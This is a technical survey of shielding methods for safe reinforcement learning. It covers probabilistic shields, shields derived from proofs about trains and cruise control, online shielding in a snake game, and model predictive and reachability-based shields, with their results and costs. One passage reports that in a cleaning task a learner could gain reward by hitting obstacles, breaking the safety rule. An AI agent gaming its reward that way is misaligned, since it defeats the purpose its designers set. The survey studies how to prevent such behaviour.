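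The splitting also explains the claim about billions of states in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The article's source for this claim is *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the Pac-Man paper. It gives the same figure of about 10¹² states for the classic maze, which is a trillion, more than the article claims. The model checker solved many small models, each with roughly a million states, rather than a single model of that size.

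For the largest maze tested, the shield required 269,426 separate runs of the model checker, which took about five and a half hours on one processor, or 0.07 seconds per run. "Billions of states" therefore describes the environment that the shield covers. The result depends on a short horizon and on dangers that can be analysed one at a time, so it doesn't show that a model checker could build a shield for any environment with a billion states. A requirement that a battery last through a mission of a thousand steps, for example, would need a much longer horizon.

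### Results in the maze and the warehouse

In the Pac-Man experiments, the learner earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 point per step. It gained 500 points for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught Pac-Man, and either event ended the game. Each test covered 300 training games. The times are for a single processor.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
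|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but the last column is a better measure of safety, because every game that Pac-Man didn't win ended in his capture. With the shield on, ghosts still caught him in 16% of games in the smallest maze, 60% in the next, 93% in the third and practically all in the largest. In the largest maze, the shield delayed his capture but rarely prevented it. His average score of 340 there means that he collected an average of at least 84 dots per game before a ghost caught him.

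Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. By the time the shield detects the danger, every action is risky. Treating the ghosts separately may have contributed, since separate calculations miss the danger of being surrounded. Relaxing δ during training may also have contributed. The paper gives neither the value of δ nor results without relaxation, so the experiments don't show how much each factor mattered.

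The warehouse results show how much protection a partial shield provides. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings closest to the exit, where all the forklifts have to pass. The learner earned 20 points for each package it loaded or delivered and 500 for delivering them all, and it lost 500 for a collision.

| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
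| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference, so a designer who knows where accidents happen can avoid most of the computation. However, 29% of runs still failed with eight crossings shielded.

Jansen and colleagues claim that shielded learning needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes". The tables don't establish this, because they compare 300 episodes with and without a shield and don't show how many more an unshielded learner would need to catch up. The learner was also very simple. In Pac-Man, its only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. A more capable learner might have avoided more ghosts by itself and gained less from the shield.

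### Tools for building probabilistic shields

The Pac-Man shield required custom programming. In 2021, Pranger and colleagues released Tempest, which they describe as the first available tool for computing shields. It extends Storm, the probabilistic model checker that Jansen and colleagues had used. Besides MDPs, Tempest accepts stochastic games, in which some events have known probabilities and an opponent chooses others. For example, a game can include both wind, modeled with known probabilities, and a second drone that may do anything.

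Pranger and colleagues tested the tool on warehouse models with 5,184 to 186,624 states, looking 14 steps ahead. A pre-shield and a post-shield took the same time to compute. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computation time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps. With four actions per state and 14 steps, the largest warehouse model would require about 10 million updates, and a model with 10¹² states would require over 50 trillion.

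Few people working on reinforcement learning adopted the tool. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to the effort of connecting it to ordinary learning software, which is mostly written in Python. Users had to extract the table of verdicts from the tool's output and write their own code to apply it. The new version, TempestPy, computes the risks from within a Python program and attaches the shield to the learning environment. The shield allows actions whose risk is within a fixed limit or, if there are none, only the least risky actions.

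The user still has to supply an MDP or a stochastic game in the modelling language of PRISM, another probabilistic model checker, and a function that translates the learner's observations into states of the model. For the MiniGridSafe family of grid environments, the software generates the model automatically, so the user needs neither. These environments include slippery floors, actions that sometimes repeat, and opponents that patrol or follow the agent.

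TempestPy also corrects a weakness in how the older tool handled games with an unlimited horizon. Value iteration usually starts with low estimates and raises them until they barely change. In the slippery corridor, a program that stops once no estimate changes by more than one in a million would stop after two rounds and report zero risk for cell A, although the true risk over unlimited time is 1. "Sound" methods guarantee how close the result is to the true value, typically by also calculating an upper bound and continuing until the two bounds nearly meet. Tempest already had such methods for MDPs, and the 2026 version adds them for games.

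Pranger and Könighofer tried the software in two small environments, with five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on a path beside lava. With risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent soon earned a high reward and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other environment, an opponent tried to catch the agent. With a risk limit of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal while avoiding capture, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to escape effectively.

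These tests measure learning and safety, but Pranger and Könighofer don't report how long the shields took to compute or how much time they added to each decision. The 2026 paper therefore doesn't update the computation times from 2020. The time added to each decision should be small, because the software computes the risks once before training and then looks them up. Pranger and Könighofer note that TempestPy is restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state individually. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which processes large sets of states together.

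## 2018–2021: Shields taken from proofs about physical systems

Tables of verdicts suit mazes better than vehicles, whose position and speed vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses a formula instead. A person writes a hybrid-system model of the vehicle, proves that a permissive controller is safe in that model, and extracts the formula from the controller. The shield evaluates the formula at each control cycle, and the learning program chooses among the actions that satisfy it.

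The controller in the proof has to be permissive because a proof about a single fixed strategy would leave the learner nothing to decide. A permissive controller rules out dangerous actions but does not determine which remaining action is fastest or uses the least energy.

### Proving that a train stops in time

Fulton and Platzer write their models in differential dynamic logic, which treats a physical system as a short program. Some steps are ordinary computer instructions, and others let time pass while differential equations determine the motion. Feng and colleagues write the train that has to stop before point e as two such programs:

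Ctrl: (a := −B) ∪ (?G; a := A)

Plant: t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}

The instruction a := −B applies the brakes. The symbol ∪ means that the controller may take either branch. The second branch begins with a test, ?G, so the train may accelerate only if G is true. G is the condition from the earlier train example:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

In Plant, the position x changes at rate v and the speed v changes at rate a until the next decision, at most T seconds later. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps a braking train from rolling backwards.

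The proof goal is Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe, where the star means that the two programs repeat any number of times and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". There are infinitely many runs, so the proof relies on a loop invariant J, which for the train is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. J holds at the start because it is also the initial condition, and it implies safety because v²/(2B) is never negative.

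Proving that J holds throughout every control cycle requires separate calculations for braking and accelerating. Braking for t seconds moves the train forward by vt − Bt²/2 and shortens its remaining stopping distance by the same amount, so the left side of J does not change. Accelerating increases both the position and the stopping distance until the cycle ends, so the left side is largest at t = T, and G is J evaluated at that moment. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks each step of such a proof.

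Suppose, for example, that the train travels at 20 metres per second, with T = 1 second, A = 1 and B = 2 metres per second squared. If it brakes immediately, it needs 20²/4 = 100 metres to stop. If it accelerates for one more second, it covers 20.5 metres, reaches 21 metres per second and then needs another 110.25 metres to stop. The shield therefore permits acceleration only if at least 130.75 metres remain.

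Feng and colleagues also prove that the controller has at least one permitted action in every state that satisfies J, which ensures that a fallback action always exists. This is easy to prove for the train because the braking branch has no test.

### Checking the motion as well as the action

A tool called ModelPlex extracts the formulas from the model. One of them, the controller monitor, takes the current state and a proposed action and returns true if the proved controller could have chosen that action. For the train, it evaluates G when the learner proposes accelerating and always accepts braking. Fulton and Platzer use this monitor as a pre-shield.

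Another formula, the model monitor, compares the vehicle's last movement with the differential equations. In the example, a train that brakes for one second should slow from 20 to 18 metres per second and travel 19 metres. On wet rails that allow a deceleration of only 1.5 metres per second squared, it would still be moving at 18.5 metres per second, and the monitor would return false. This warning may come too late, because a train that started braking 100 metres before its stopping point would need 133 metres to stop on those rails.

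Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the learner reaches is safe, whatever the learning algorithm. When the model monitor detects a mismatch, their algorithm lifts all restrictions until the observed motion fits the model again. They reason that the proof no longer justifies preferring one action to another. The learner may then do something harmful, but it may also find a way out that the model would have ruled out. They also tried giving the learner an extra reward for returning from unmodelled situations to states where the model applies.

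They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. The learner could increase the gap, reduce it or keep the relative speed constant. The shield always allowed it to increase the gap, but allowed it to close in only if enough distance remained. After training with tabular Q-learning, Fulton and Platzer ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which a crash was unavoidable. In a further test, they reduced the gap by 2 units with 5% probability, which the model did not allow for. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

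| | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with shield | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, no shield | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed gap, with shield | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed gap, no shield | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shield prevented every crash when the model was accurate and nearly every crash when it was slightly wrong. But the shielded car followed the other car steadily from only 4% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer's figures show that it fell behind more than five times as often as the unshielded car, although their text says it did so less often. The shielded car fell behind more often partly because the unshielded car usually crashed first. The experiment counted outcomes rather than blocked actions, so it does not show whether the shield was too strict or the learner too simple.

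The extra reward for returning to modelled states made little difference when disturbances were small. At the highest disturbance level, 50%, it reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34. Fulton and Platzer describe their experiments as preliminary.

### Keeping a list of candidate models

Lifting all restrictions when the model fails leaves the vehicle without a guarantee just when it may need one. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses this by starting with several models, each with its own proof and monitors. After each control cycle, the shield removes the models that do not fit the observed motion, and it allows only actions that are safe in every remaining model.

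Suppose a designer does not know how well the train will brake and lists three possibilities. With the same speed, acceleration and cycle time as before, the distances are:

| Braking rate in the model (m/s²) | Distance to stop | Distance required before accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 m | 241 m |
| 1.5 | 133.3 m | 167.5 m |
| 2 | 100 m | 130.75 m |

At first, the shield must allow for the worst case, so it requires 241 metres. If the train brakes while travelling at 20 metres per second and slows to 18 after one second, only the last model fits the observation. The next time the train reaches 20 metres per second, the shield requires 130.75 metres. The shield has become more permissive without the train ever taking an action that was unsafe in the true model.

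The safety proof follows the same reasoning. The true model always fits the observations, so the shield never removes it and allows only actions that are safe in it. But this works only if the true model is on the list from the start. If the train actually brakes at 1.8, one application of the brakes eliminates all three candidates. The published algorithm then allows every action, because no model remains to check actions against. Designers can avoid this by using models with ranges instead of exact values, but wider ranges make the shield block more actions.

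The list also shrinks only if the learner takes an action on which the models disagree. All three models make the same prediction about acceleration, so the learner has to brake the train to find out which is right. Fulton and Platzer therefore developed a version that sometimes prioritizes safe actions on which the models disagree. They prove that this version almost surely ends up with only the true model, provided that every state offers a safe action that can expose each wrong model. This condition fails when the train is stationary, because braking then has no effect.

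Because proving every candidate model by hand would be laborious, Fulton and Platzer wrote programs that change a model and adapt its proof together. One inserts a measured value for an unknown parameter. Another adds a disturbance to the equations and increases the controller's safety margins to match. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, so that the list of candidates can include both possibilities. They also describe a program that derives linear differential equations from recorded data and produces a controller and safety proof for them. These programs work best before operation, because changing models and proofs takes considerable computation.

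The main experiment used cruise control again, but with an unknown factor that multiplied the effect of the car's acceleration. This factor could change between episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, the new method had no safety violations, 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method, and a higher total reward. The list contained the true model by design, so the result confirms the theorem but does not show how often a designer would list the right model for a real car.

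In another experiment, a car drove through an intersection shared with another vehicle and then past a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The shield restored the full list of models when the car moved from one task to the next. Without such a reset, the shield never restores a model it has discarded. If rain starts halfway through the train's journey, for example, the shield may already have eliminated the model for wet rails.

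### Finding obstacles with a camera

In both of these papers, the simulator gave the shield exact positions. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues instead used an object detector, a neural network that finds objects in camera images. They trained it on artificial pictures made by pasting one image of each relevant object at random places on a background. The detector only needs to recognise objects that matter for safety. The learner receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the shield's model leaves out.

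Their simplest example is a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle. It may choose any acceleration a between −B and A, and the detector may misjudge the distance by up to a known amount ε. If d is the measured distance, the shield allows the action when

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

With ε = 0 and a = A, this condition is equivalent to the train's, apart from the strict inequality. The shield can now allow moderate actions as well as the two extremes. At 20 metres per second, with the same illustrative values for A, B and T, the vehicle may keep its speed for another second if more than 120 metres remain. With 110 metres left, it must slow down, but a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared is enough for the next second. If the detector can be wrong by 5 metres, each required distance increases by 5 metres.

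Hunt and colleagues use a post-shield, which replaces a rejected action with a random one from the safe set. They prefer this to a fixed replacement, with which the learner could not distinguish the rejected action from the safe one and would have no incentive to avoid it. They prove that the best policy behind this shield is also the best of all safe policies in the original environment. "Safe" here means allowed by the formula, so a better policy may exist if the formula blocks harmless actions.

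They compared shielded and unshielded versions of proximal policy optimization in four simulated environments. The preprint, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), gives these medians over at least four runs:

| Environment | Reward without / with shield | Unsafe actions without / with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting X symbols and avoiding O symbols | 10.5 / 10.5 | 7,500 / 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 / 967 | 13,983 / 0 |
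| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 / 0.228 | 3,733 / 0 |
| Cleaning up among obstacles | −0.25 / −0.225 | 3,819 / 0 |

The shield prevented all unsafe actions without noticeably lowering the reward, and it nearly doubled the reward in cruise control. In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle removed the obstacle and created more mess to collect, so a learner could gain reward by breaking the safety rule. Both learners performed poorly in this task and in the goal-reaching task, so these two tests show that the shield prevents collisions, but not that a learner can master a difficult task while shielded.

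The guarantee now depends on the detector as well as the physical model. Hunt and colleagues called their assumptions "mild and reasonable" in 2020, but by 2021 they described the assumption about the detector as strong. They acknowledged that no method existed for verifying that a detector's errors stay within a given bound, and that there was no convincing evidence that such a bound covers all the ways detectors fail. For example, adding a few metres to the safety margin would not help if the detector missed an obstacle altogether. The experiments also assumed separate sensors for speed and heading, and the shield did not use a model monitor to check whether the vehicle moved as expected.

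### The price of a cheap formula

These shields can describe continuous motion without dividing it into cells. A table covering 10 kilometres of track in steps of 1 metre, and speeds up to 50 metres per second in steps of 0.1, would need 5 million entries and would be valid for only one combination of A, B and T. The train's formula works for other combinations too, and takes fewer than ten arithmetic operations per decision once the constant terms are known.

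Runtime cost also grows slowly as the environment becomes more complicated. Hunt and colleagues say the safety check grows linearly with the number of object types, and a computer can check its parts in parallel. Running their detector probably takes much longer than evaluating the formula, because published speeds for its design range from 52 to 142 images per second, or about 7 to 19 milliseconds per image. Finding a replacement action can also be slow if the formula describes a complicated set of safe actions, but in their experiments the set was simple enough to sample directly.

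Most of the work falls to the person who writes the model and the proof. Feng and colleagues write that a computer can in principle settle all the proof obligations if the differential equations have polynomial solutions and the model contains no unknown functions. The train meets both conditions, but somebody still has to supply the invariant. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide every safety question, and Hunt and colleagues describe verification as difficult in practice. Their experiments used models of cruise control and obstacle avoidance that other researchers had already proved safe, so they do not measure the work required for a new machine. Later researchers developed ways to compute shields for continuous states automatically.

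Errors can also arise between the proof and the running program. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from the tool's output into Python and ran them in a simulation that advanced in discrete steps. They note that a verified compiler for such models can remove this uncertainty, but they did not use it in their prototype.

The train's shield is as permissive as its model allows, because a train that violates the invariant would overrun the stopping point even with immediate full braking. In more complicated systems, an expert may have to settle for an invariant that excludes some safe states. Conservative constants can also make a shield stricter than necessary. If the train makes a decision every tenth of a second but the designer sets T to one second, the shield requires 130.75 metres before accelerating when 103 would be enough. If the designer also assumes a braking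 rate of 1 instead of the actual 2, the requirement rises to 241 metres.

These proofs, like the shields computed from games, use no probabilities, so a shield that allows for rare brake faults has to treat the brakes as always weak. A list of candidate models reduces this caution only for the alternatives listed in advance. Feng and colleagues criticise such finite lists for limiting the kinds of uncertainty a model can express. In 2025 they replaced the lists with unknown parameters that the shield estimates during operation.

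## 2020–2024: Checking safety while the system runs

A table of verdicts covers every state, including many the system never enters. Around 2020, researchers began to build shields that analyse only the system's current situation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* did this for probabilistic shields. It extended a method that Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) had applied to a computer game in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*. Other researchers developed similar checks for vehicles and robots.

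### Using the time between decisions

Online shielding suits an agent that doesn't have to decide at every step. The agent moves through a network of locations and makes decisions only at some of them, such as the crossings in a system of corridors. At a crossing, it picks a corridor and follows it to the next crossing. Other agents move through the same network, and the designer supplies the probabilities of each one's choice of next corridor.

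When a robot enters a corridor five cells long, the shield starts work on the decision at the far end:

1. It lists every situation that may exist when the robot arrives. The robot's own position is certain, but each of the other agents will have moved five cells.
2. From each of these situations, it follows every corridor the robot could take next and every later move by any agent, for h further steps. This gives a small MDP of the near future.
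3. For each corridor, the model checker computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision, averaged over the possible arrival situations.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one, using the same rule with δ as the Pac-Man shield.

An action's average risk can be misleading once the other agents have moved. Suppose another robot will turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Corridor A has a collision risk of 0 if that robot turns left and 0.5 if it turns right, for an average of 0.05. Corridor B has a risk of 0.1 either way. With δ = 1, the shield allows only A. If the other robot then turns right, A's risk is 0.5 and the shield should allow only B. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recalculate the risks after another agent makes a choice, if enough time remains. Only the starting state changes,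 so the program can reuse earlier results.

If the analysis is late, the robot has to wait at the crossing. Waiting is harmless for many factory robots but would be dangerous for a car on a motorway. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method when the average time between decisions is longer than the average analysis time, though a slow analysis can still finish late. They also advise a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings, because otherwise the check can end while the robot is still in a corridor it can't leave.

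### How the work grows with the horizon

If each step can lead to b different successors, there are up to bʰ paths of h steps. A drone that may end each step in its own cell or in any of the eight cells around it has b = 9, which gives 9⁵ = 59,049 possible paths over five steps and about 12 quintillion over 20.

Many of these paths meet in the same cell after the same number of steps, so the model checker has to analyse what follows only once. If each combination of cell and step counts as one state, the drone's model has 286 states with a horizon of five and 12,341 with a horizon of 20. The number of paths therefore greatly overestimates the model checker's work for a single drone on an open grid. The estimate is more accurate when the state includes a history that distinguishes the paths.

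The game in the experiments, a two-player version of *Snake*, has such a history, because a snake's body records its recent turns. Könighofer and colleagues bound the number of states by a multiple of

h × lᵃ × lᵉ

where l is the length of the snakes, and a and e are the numbers of crossings that the two snakes can reach within the horizon. With l = 10, h = 15 and two crossings each, the expression equals 150,000. With three crossings each, it equals 15 million. Extra decisions therefore add far more to the bound than extra steps along a corridor, and a third snake would add another factor of the same kind.

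### The snake experiments

Each player steers a snake through a maze and tries to collect all the apples of its own colour first. A snake that runs into the other one loses. A learning program controlled one snake, and an agent trained beforehand controlled the other. The researchers timed 200 shield computations for horizons from 10 to 29 steps:

| Horizon | Average time | Slowest computation |
|---|---|---|
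| Up to 17 steps | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 steps | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 steps | over 10 seconds | minutes |

The slowest time roughly tripled between 17 and 20 steps, or grew by a factor of about 1.4 per step. At that rate, nine more steps would raise three seconds to about 80, which is consistent with the last row. Increasing the snakes' length from 10 to 15 made only a slight difference, although if each snake had two crossings, it would multiply the theoretical bound by about five. The experiment did not vary the number of crossings separately.

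Könighofer and colleagues compare these times with the roughly six hours that the offline Pac-Man shield needed for a horizon of ten. The games differ, and the six hours produced a reusable table, whereas each online computation serves one decision. At one second per decision, an online shield would reach six hours of computing after 21,600 decisions. If a learner plays thousands of games, an online shield can therefore need more computing time than a table, provided the table is small enough to compute.

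With a horizon of 15, a simple learner never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while a learner trained and tested without a shield won 54.

In 2022, the researchers added learners based on deep Q-networks. One of these received rewards that encouraged it to cut off the other snake, which is a risky tactic. They trained four versions of it, two of which also received a penalty of 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one that had a fixed risk limit of 0.01:

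| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with limit 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with limit 0.01, plus penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with limit 0.5, plus penalties | 741 | 925 |

The learners trained behind a shield played worst without one. Penalties helped, but learners trained with them still played worse than the one that had experienced real collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for an action that might cause a collision several moves later is harder to learn from than the collision itself. With the shield on, no version lost through a collision, and the type of training made little difference. The strictest shields also slightly lowered a more cautious learner's reward during training. They kept it away from apples whenever there was a small risk, which gave the other snake time to win.

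### Checking that a backup controller can still recover

A car has no idle time between decisions, and its speed and position vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed a check that follows one path instead of many. The designer supplies a backup controller, such as one that brakes hard, and a set of states in which that controller can keep the system safe forever, such as standing still.

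Before each action, the shield simulates one step with the learned controller's choice, then up to N steps with the backup controller. If the simulated system reaches the safe set without passing through an unsafe state, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller for this step and checks the learned controller again at the next. Control engineers call this kind of switching between an advanced controller and a trusted one the simplex architecture.

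For the train that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the shield simulates one second of acceleration and then 10.5 seconds of full braking. It accepts the acceleration if at least 130.75 metres remain, the same distance the proved formula requires. This method needs no invariant for the moving train, but the shield must repeat the simulation at every step.

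The computation grows in proportion to N, because the shield simulates one path. This assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, so each action has exactly one outcome. Bastani gives no times in seconds. If a result is late, the shield can treat it as "not recoverable" and use the backup action, which the previous check has already approved, so the delay does not endanger the system.

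Unlike in online shielding, a short horizon here makes the shield less permissive without weakening its guarantee. With a horizon of five seconds, for example, the train must be able to finish braking within five seconds, so the shield would keep it at or below 10 metres per second even on an empty track.

Some systems have no safe state as simple as standing still. In Bastani's experiment, a cart has to move right while balancing a pole, and without control, even an upright pole falls at the slightest disturbance. Bastani uses a simple feedback controller to hold the pole up and computes in advance a region in which this controller provably works. A second controller steers the system into this region. It needs no proof because the shield tests it by simulation each time, so it can even be a trained neural network.

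The pole was allowed to lean up to 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees, and the shield looked 100 steps ahead. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned controller stayed safe with or without the shield, and the shield shortened the distance the cart travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, the shielded controller kept the pole within its limit in every state it visited, while the unshielded one did so in almost none. A version without the recovery controller was also safe but barely moved, because it could never leave the region around the balanced position.

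The guarantee does not strictly cover this experiment, because the method for computing the region requires polynomial dynamics and Bastani used a polynomial approximation of the cart and pole. He acknowledges this limitation but argues that such approximations are accurate enough in practice.

### Planning a better recovery

Braking is safe but may prevent the system from finishing its task. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle may propose the same unsafe action at the next step, and the shield would then stop it again. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) keeps Bastani's check but replaces the backup action with a planned one.

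When the check rejects an action, a planner searches for a sequence of five actions that earns a high reward. It adds the rewards over those five steps to the learner's estimate of the reward that will follow. The plain backup controller must be able to recover from every state the planner considers. The robot carries out the first action of the plan and then checks the learned controller again. If the planner finds no such sequence, the backup controller takes over. The learner receives a penalty for the rejected action and also learns from the planned one.

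They tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal. In some tasks, rotating walls with small openings surrounded the goal. For a robot that controls its acceleration in every direction, the averages over five training runs were:

| Environment | Shield interventions per episode, backup / planned | Final reward, backup / planned |
|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 / 9.3 | −1.3 / 13.2 |
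| One rotating wall | 0.2 / 0.1 | 11.6 / 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | 28.3 / 4.5 | 11.5 / 12.7 |
| Two thick rotating walls | 239.8 / 24.2 | −0.9 / 13.0 |

With the plain backup controller, the shield kept pushing the robot out of the first opening in the thick walls, and in most runs the learner never got past it. Planning helped less with a two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, where interventions fell from 144.9 to 105.2. Across all eight tasks with moving objects, the published results average 21.3 interventions with planning and 90.4 without. This matches the 76% reduction the paper reports, although the averages in its text are 24.7 and 124.1.

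Planning took 0.4 seconds per step on average when the shield intervened. The program was unoptimised Python running on one processor core, so faster code should reduce this time considerably. The planner samples ten actions at each state it expands, so a complete search five steps deep would cover 100,000 action sequences, but it explored only about 1,000 states. In another test, the effort of searching to the full depth grew roughly exponentially as the horizon increased from two to nine steps.

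A longer planning horizon mainly improves the reward, because the recoverability check already ensures safety. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited sampling, the bound on reward lost through recovery actions shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon and γ is the learner's discount factor per step. With a common value of γ = 0.99, five steps reduce this bound by only 5%, so the theorem does not explain why a five-step horizon worked well. The learner's estimate of later rewards probably contributed more. In the task with thick walls, horizons of five and nine eventually gave the same performance, while a horizon of one did much worse.

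### Enclosing every possible motion

A single simulated path is reliable only if nothing disturbs the system. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) compute a set that contains every motion the system could make under the available actions and any disturbance within stated bounds.

Suppose the train can accelerate at any rate a between −2 and 1 metres per second squared, and disturbances can shift its position by up to 0.1 metres in one second. Starting at 20 metres per second, it travels between 20 + a/2 − 0.1 and 20 + a/2 + 0.1 metres in that second. The shield keeps a as a variable in these formulas. If an obstacle stands 20.2 metres ahead, the condition 20 + a/2 + 0.1 ≤ 20.2 gives a ≤ 0.2. When the controller proposes a = 1, the shield substitutes 0.2, the closest value that meets the condition.

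For a car that steers, the exact formulas are too complicated, so the method uses polynomials and adds the approximation error to the disturbance. The shield also has to consider that the car may pass an obstacle on either side. This turns the search for the closest safe action into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices, which can take very long in the worst case. In the experiments, it was fast on average:

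| System | Time covered by each plan | Average time to find the action |
|---|---|---|
| Real model racing car | 2 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| Simulated car in traffic | 0.8 seconds | 0.043 seconds |
| Simulated quadrotor in two dimensions | 0.5 seconds | 0.004 seconds |

These times cover only the optimisation. The researchers computed the enclosing sets beforehand, up to 256 of them for one system, and the shield extracted the relevant part during operation. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so computing them beforehand is not possible for every system. Computing them during operation takes time proportional to the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling the variables multiplies the time by 32. The paper does not give worst-case times.

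In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the learned controller crashed ten times without the shield and never with it. It reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios with the shield and 1,907 without it. The shield was built for traffic in which other drivers obey the rules, so the result doesn't cover drivers who break them. On the quadrotor, the shielded learner converged in 400,000 training steps. A learner that received penalties instead of a shield needed 2 million steps and still broke the safety rule afterwards.

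The shield rarely had to intervene in traffic, but in a test with a quadrotor in a cluttered tunnel it changed the controller's action in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. An earlier reachability shield intervened equally often, so both shields did much of the steering. The earlier shield's corrections were slightly larger, averaging 1.22 metres per second compared with 1.13 for the newer one.

### When a finite check gives an unlimited guarantee

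The train with an obstacle 20.2 metres ahead passes its one-second check and then hits the obstacle at about 20 metres per second. The check was correct, but its horizon was too short. To prevent the crash, the shield would have had to check the whole braking manoeuvre, which takes ten seconds and 100 metres from this speed. A faster train would need a longer horizon.

A terminal condition solves this problem. The shield accepts an action only if a plan exists that ends in a state from which the system can stay safe forever. Bastani proves that this keeps the system safe indefinitely. The system starts with such a plan, and at each later step either the shield confirms a new complete plan or the system follows the rest of the old one, so it always has a safe way to continue.

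*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) gives braking to a stop as an example of such a plan. But standing still is a valid end state only if nothing will hit the stationary system. The safe area also must not shrink after the check. If a pedestrian steps into the stretch of road a car needs to brake, the old plan no longer works, unless the model included this possibility.

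The basic shield from Kochdumper and colleagues has no terminal condition, so it guarantees safety only until the plan ends. They suggest extending the guarantee by either requiring every plan to end in a safe stop or adding a separate emergency planner. To handle late results safely, the shield reserves a fixed time for the calculation, predicts every state the system could reach in that time, and plans from there. If the calculation still isn't finished, the system continues with the previous plan or carries out an emergency manoeuvre. In traffic, each plan lasted 0.8 seconds and the shield replaced it after 0.4, leaving 0.4 seconds of checked driving.

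Online shielding has no terminal condition either. It could use one on a map with refuges that no other agent can enter. Where every location carries some risk, it needs a finite horizon because risk accumulates, as with the offline Pac-Man shield, not because it computes during operation. Researchers measured the horizon's effect more systematically in 2026, with values from 6 to 200 steps. Others developed shields that grow between episodes under a fixed risk limit.

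Random disturbances also weaken the guarantee of model predictive shielding. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), the robust version uses repeated random simulations to establish that recovery is sufficiently likely, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability. The designer must still describe which states are safe.

### What the shields updated during operation

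Model predictive shielding can guarantee safety indefinitely from a finite simulation, so Feng and colleagues are only partly right that online methods look only a limited distance ahead and need more time to be more precise. More precision does take more time with enclosing sets, which become more accurate when the shield uses smaller time steps or splits the sets into parts. The trade-off can be small, though. In the traffic test, merging similar constraints cut the average time from 0.043 to 0.035 seconds, and the car reached its goal in only one fewer scenario.

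The experiments tested adaptivity, the supposed benefit, much less. In the snake game, the shield recalculated when the opponent moved, but the opponent's assumed behaviour and the map stayed the same. An offline table would also give a different verdict for each opponent position. Könighofer and colleagues say their method can handle changing and unknown environments. This is plausible because the shield builds a new model for every decision, but their experiments did not include such a change.

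Bastani's modified test lengthened the runs but kept the same physics and added no new obstacles. Banerjee and colleagues used moving obstacles, but their model already contained the rules for the movement, and they list the need for a perfect deterministic model as a limitation. The racing car provides the clearest evidence of adaptation. Its controller had trained on four other maps, and the shield used laser measurements to locate an obstacle on the new one. The car crashed into this obstacle when it ran without the shield, but drove round it to the goal when the shield was on.

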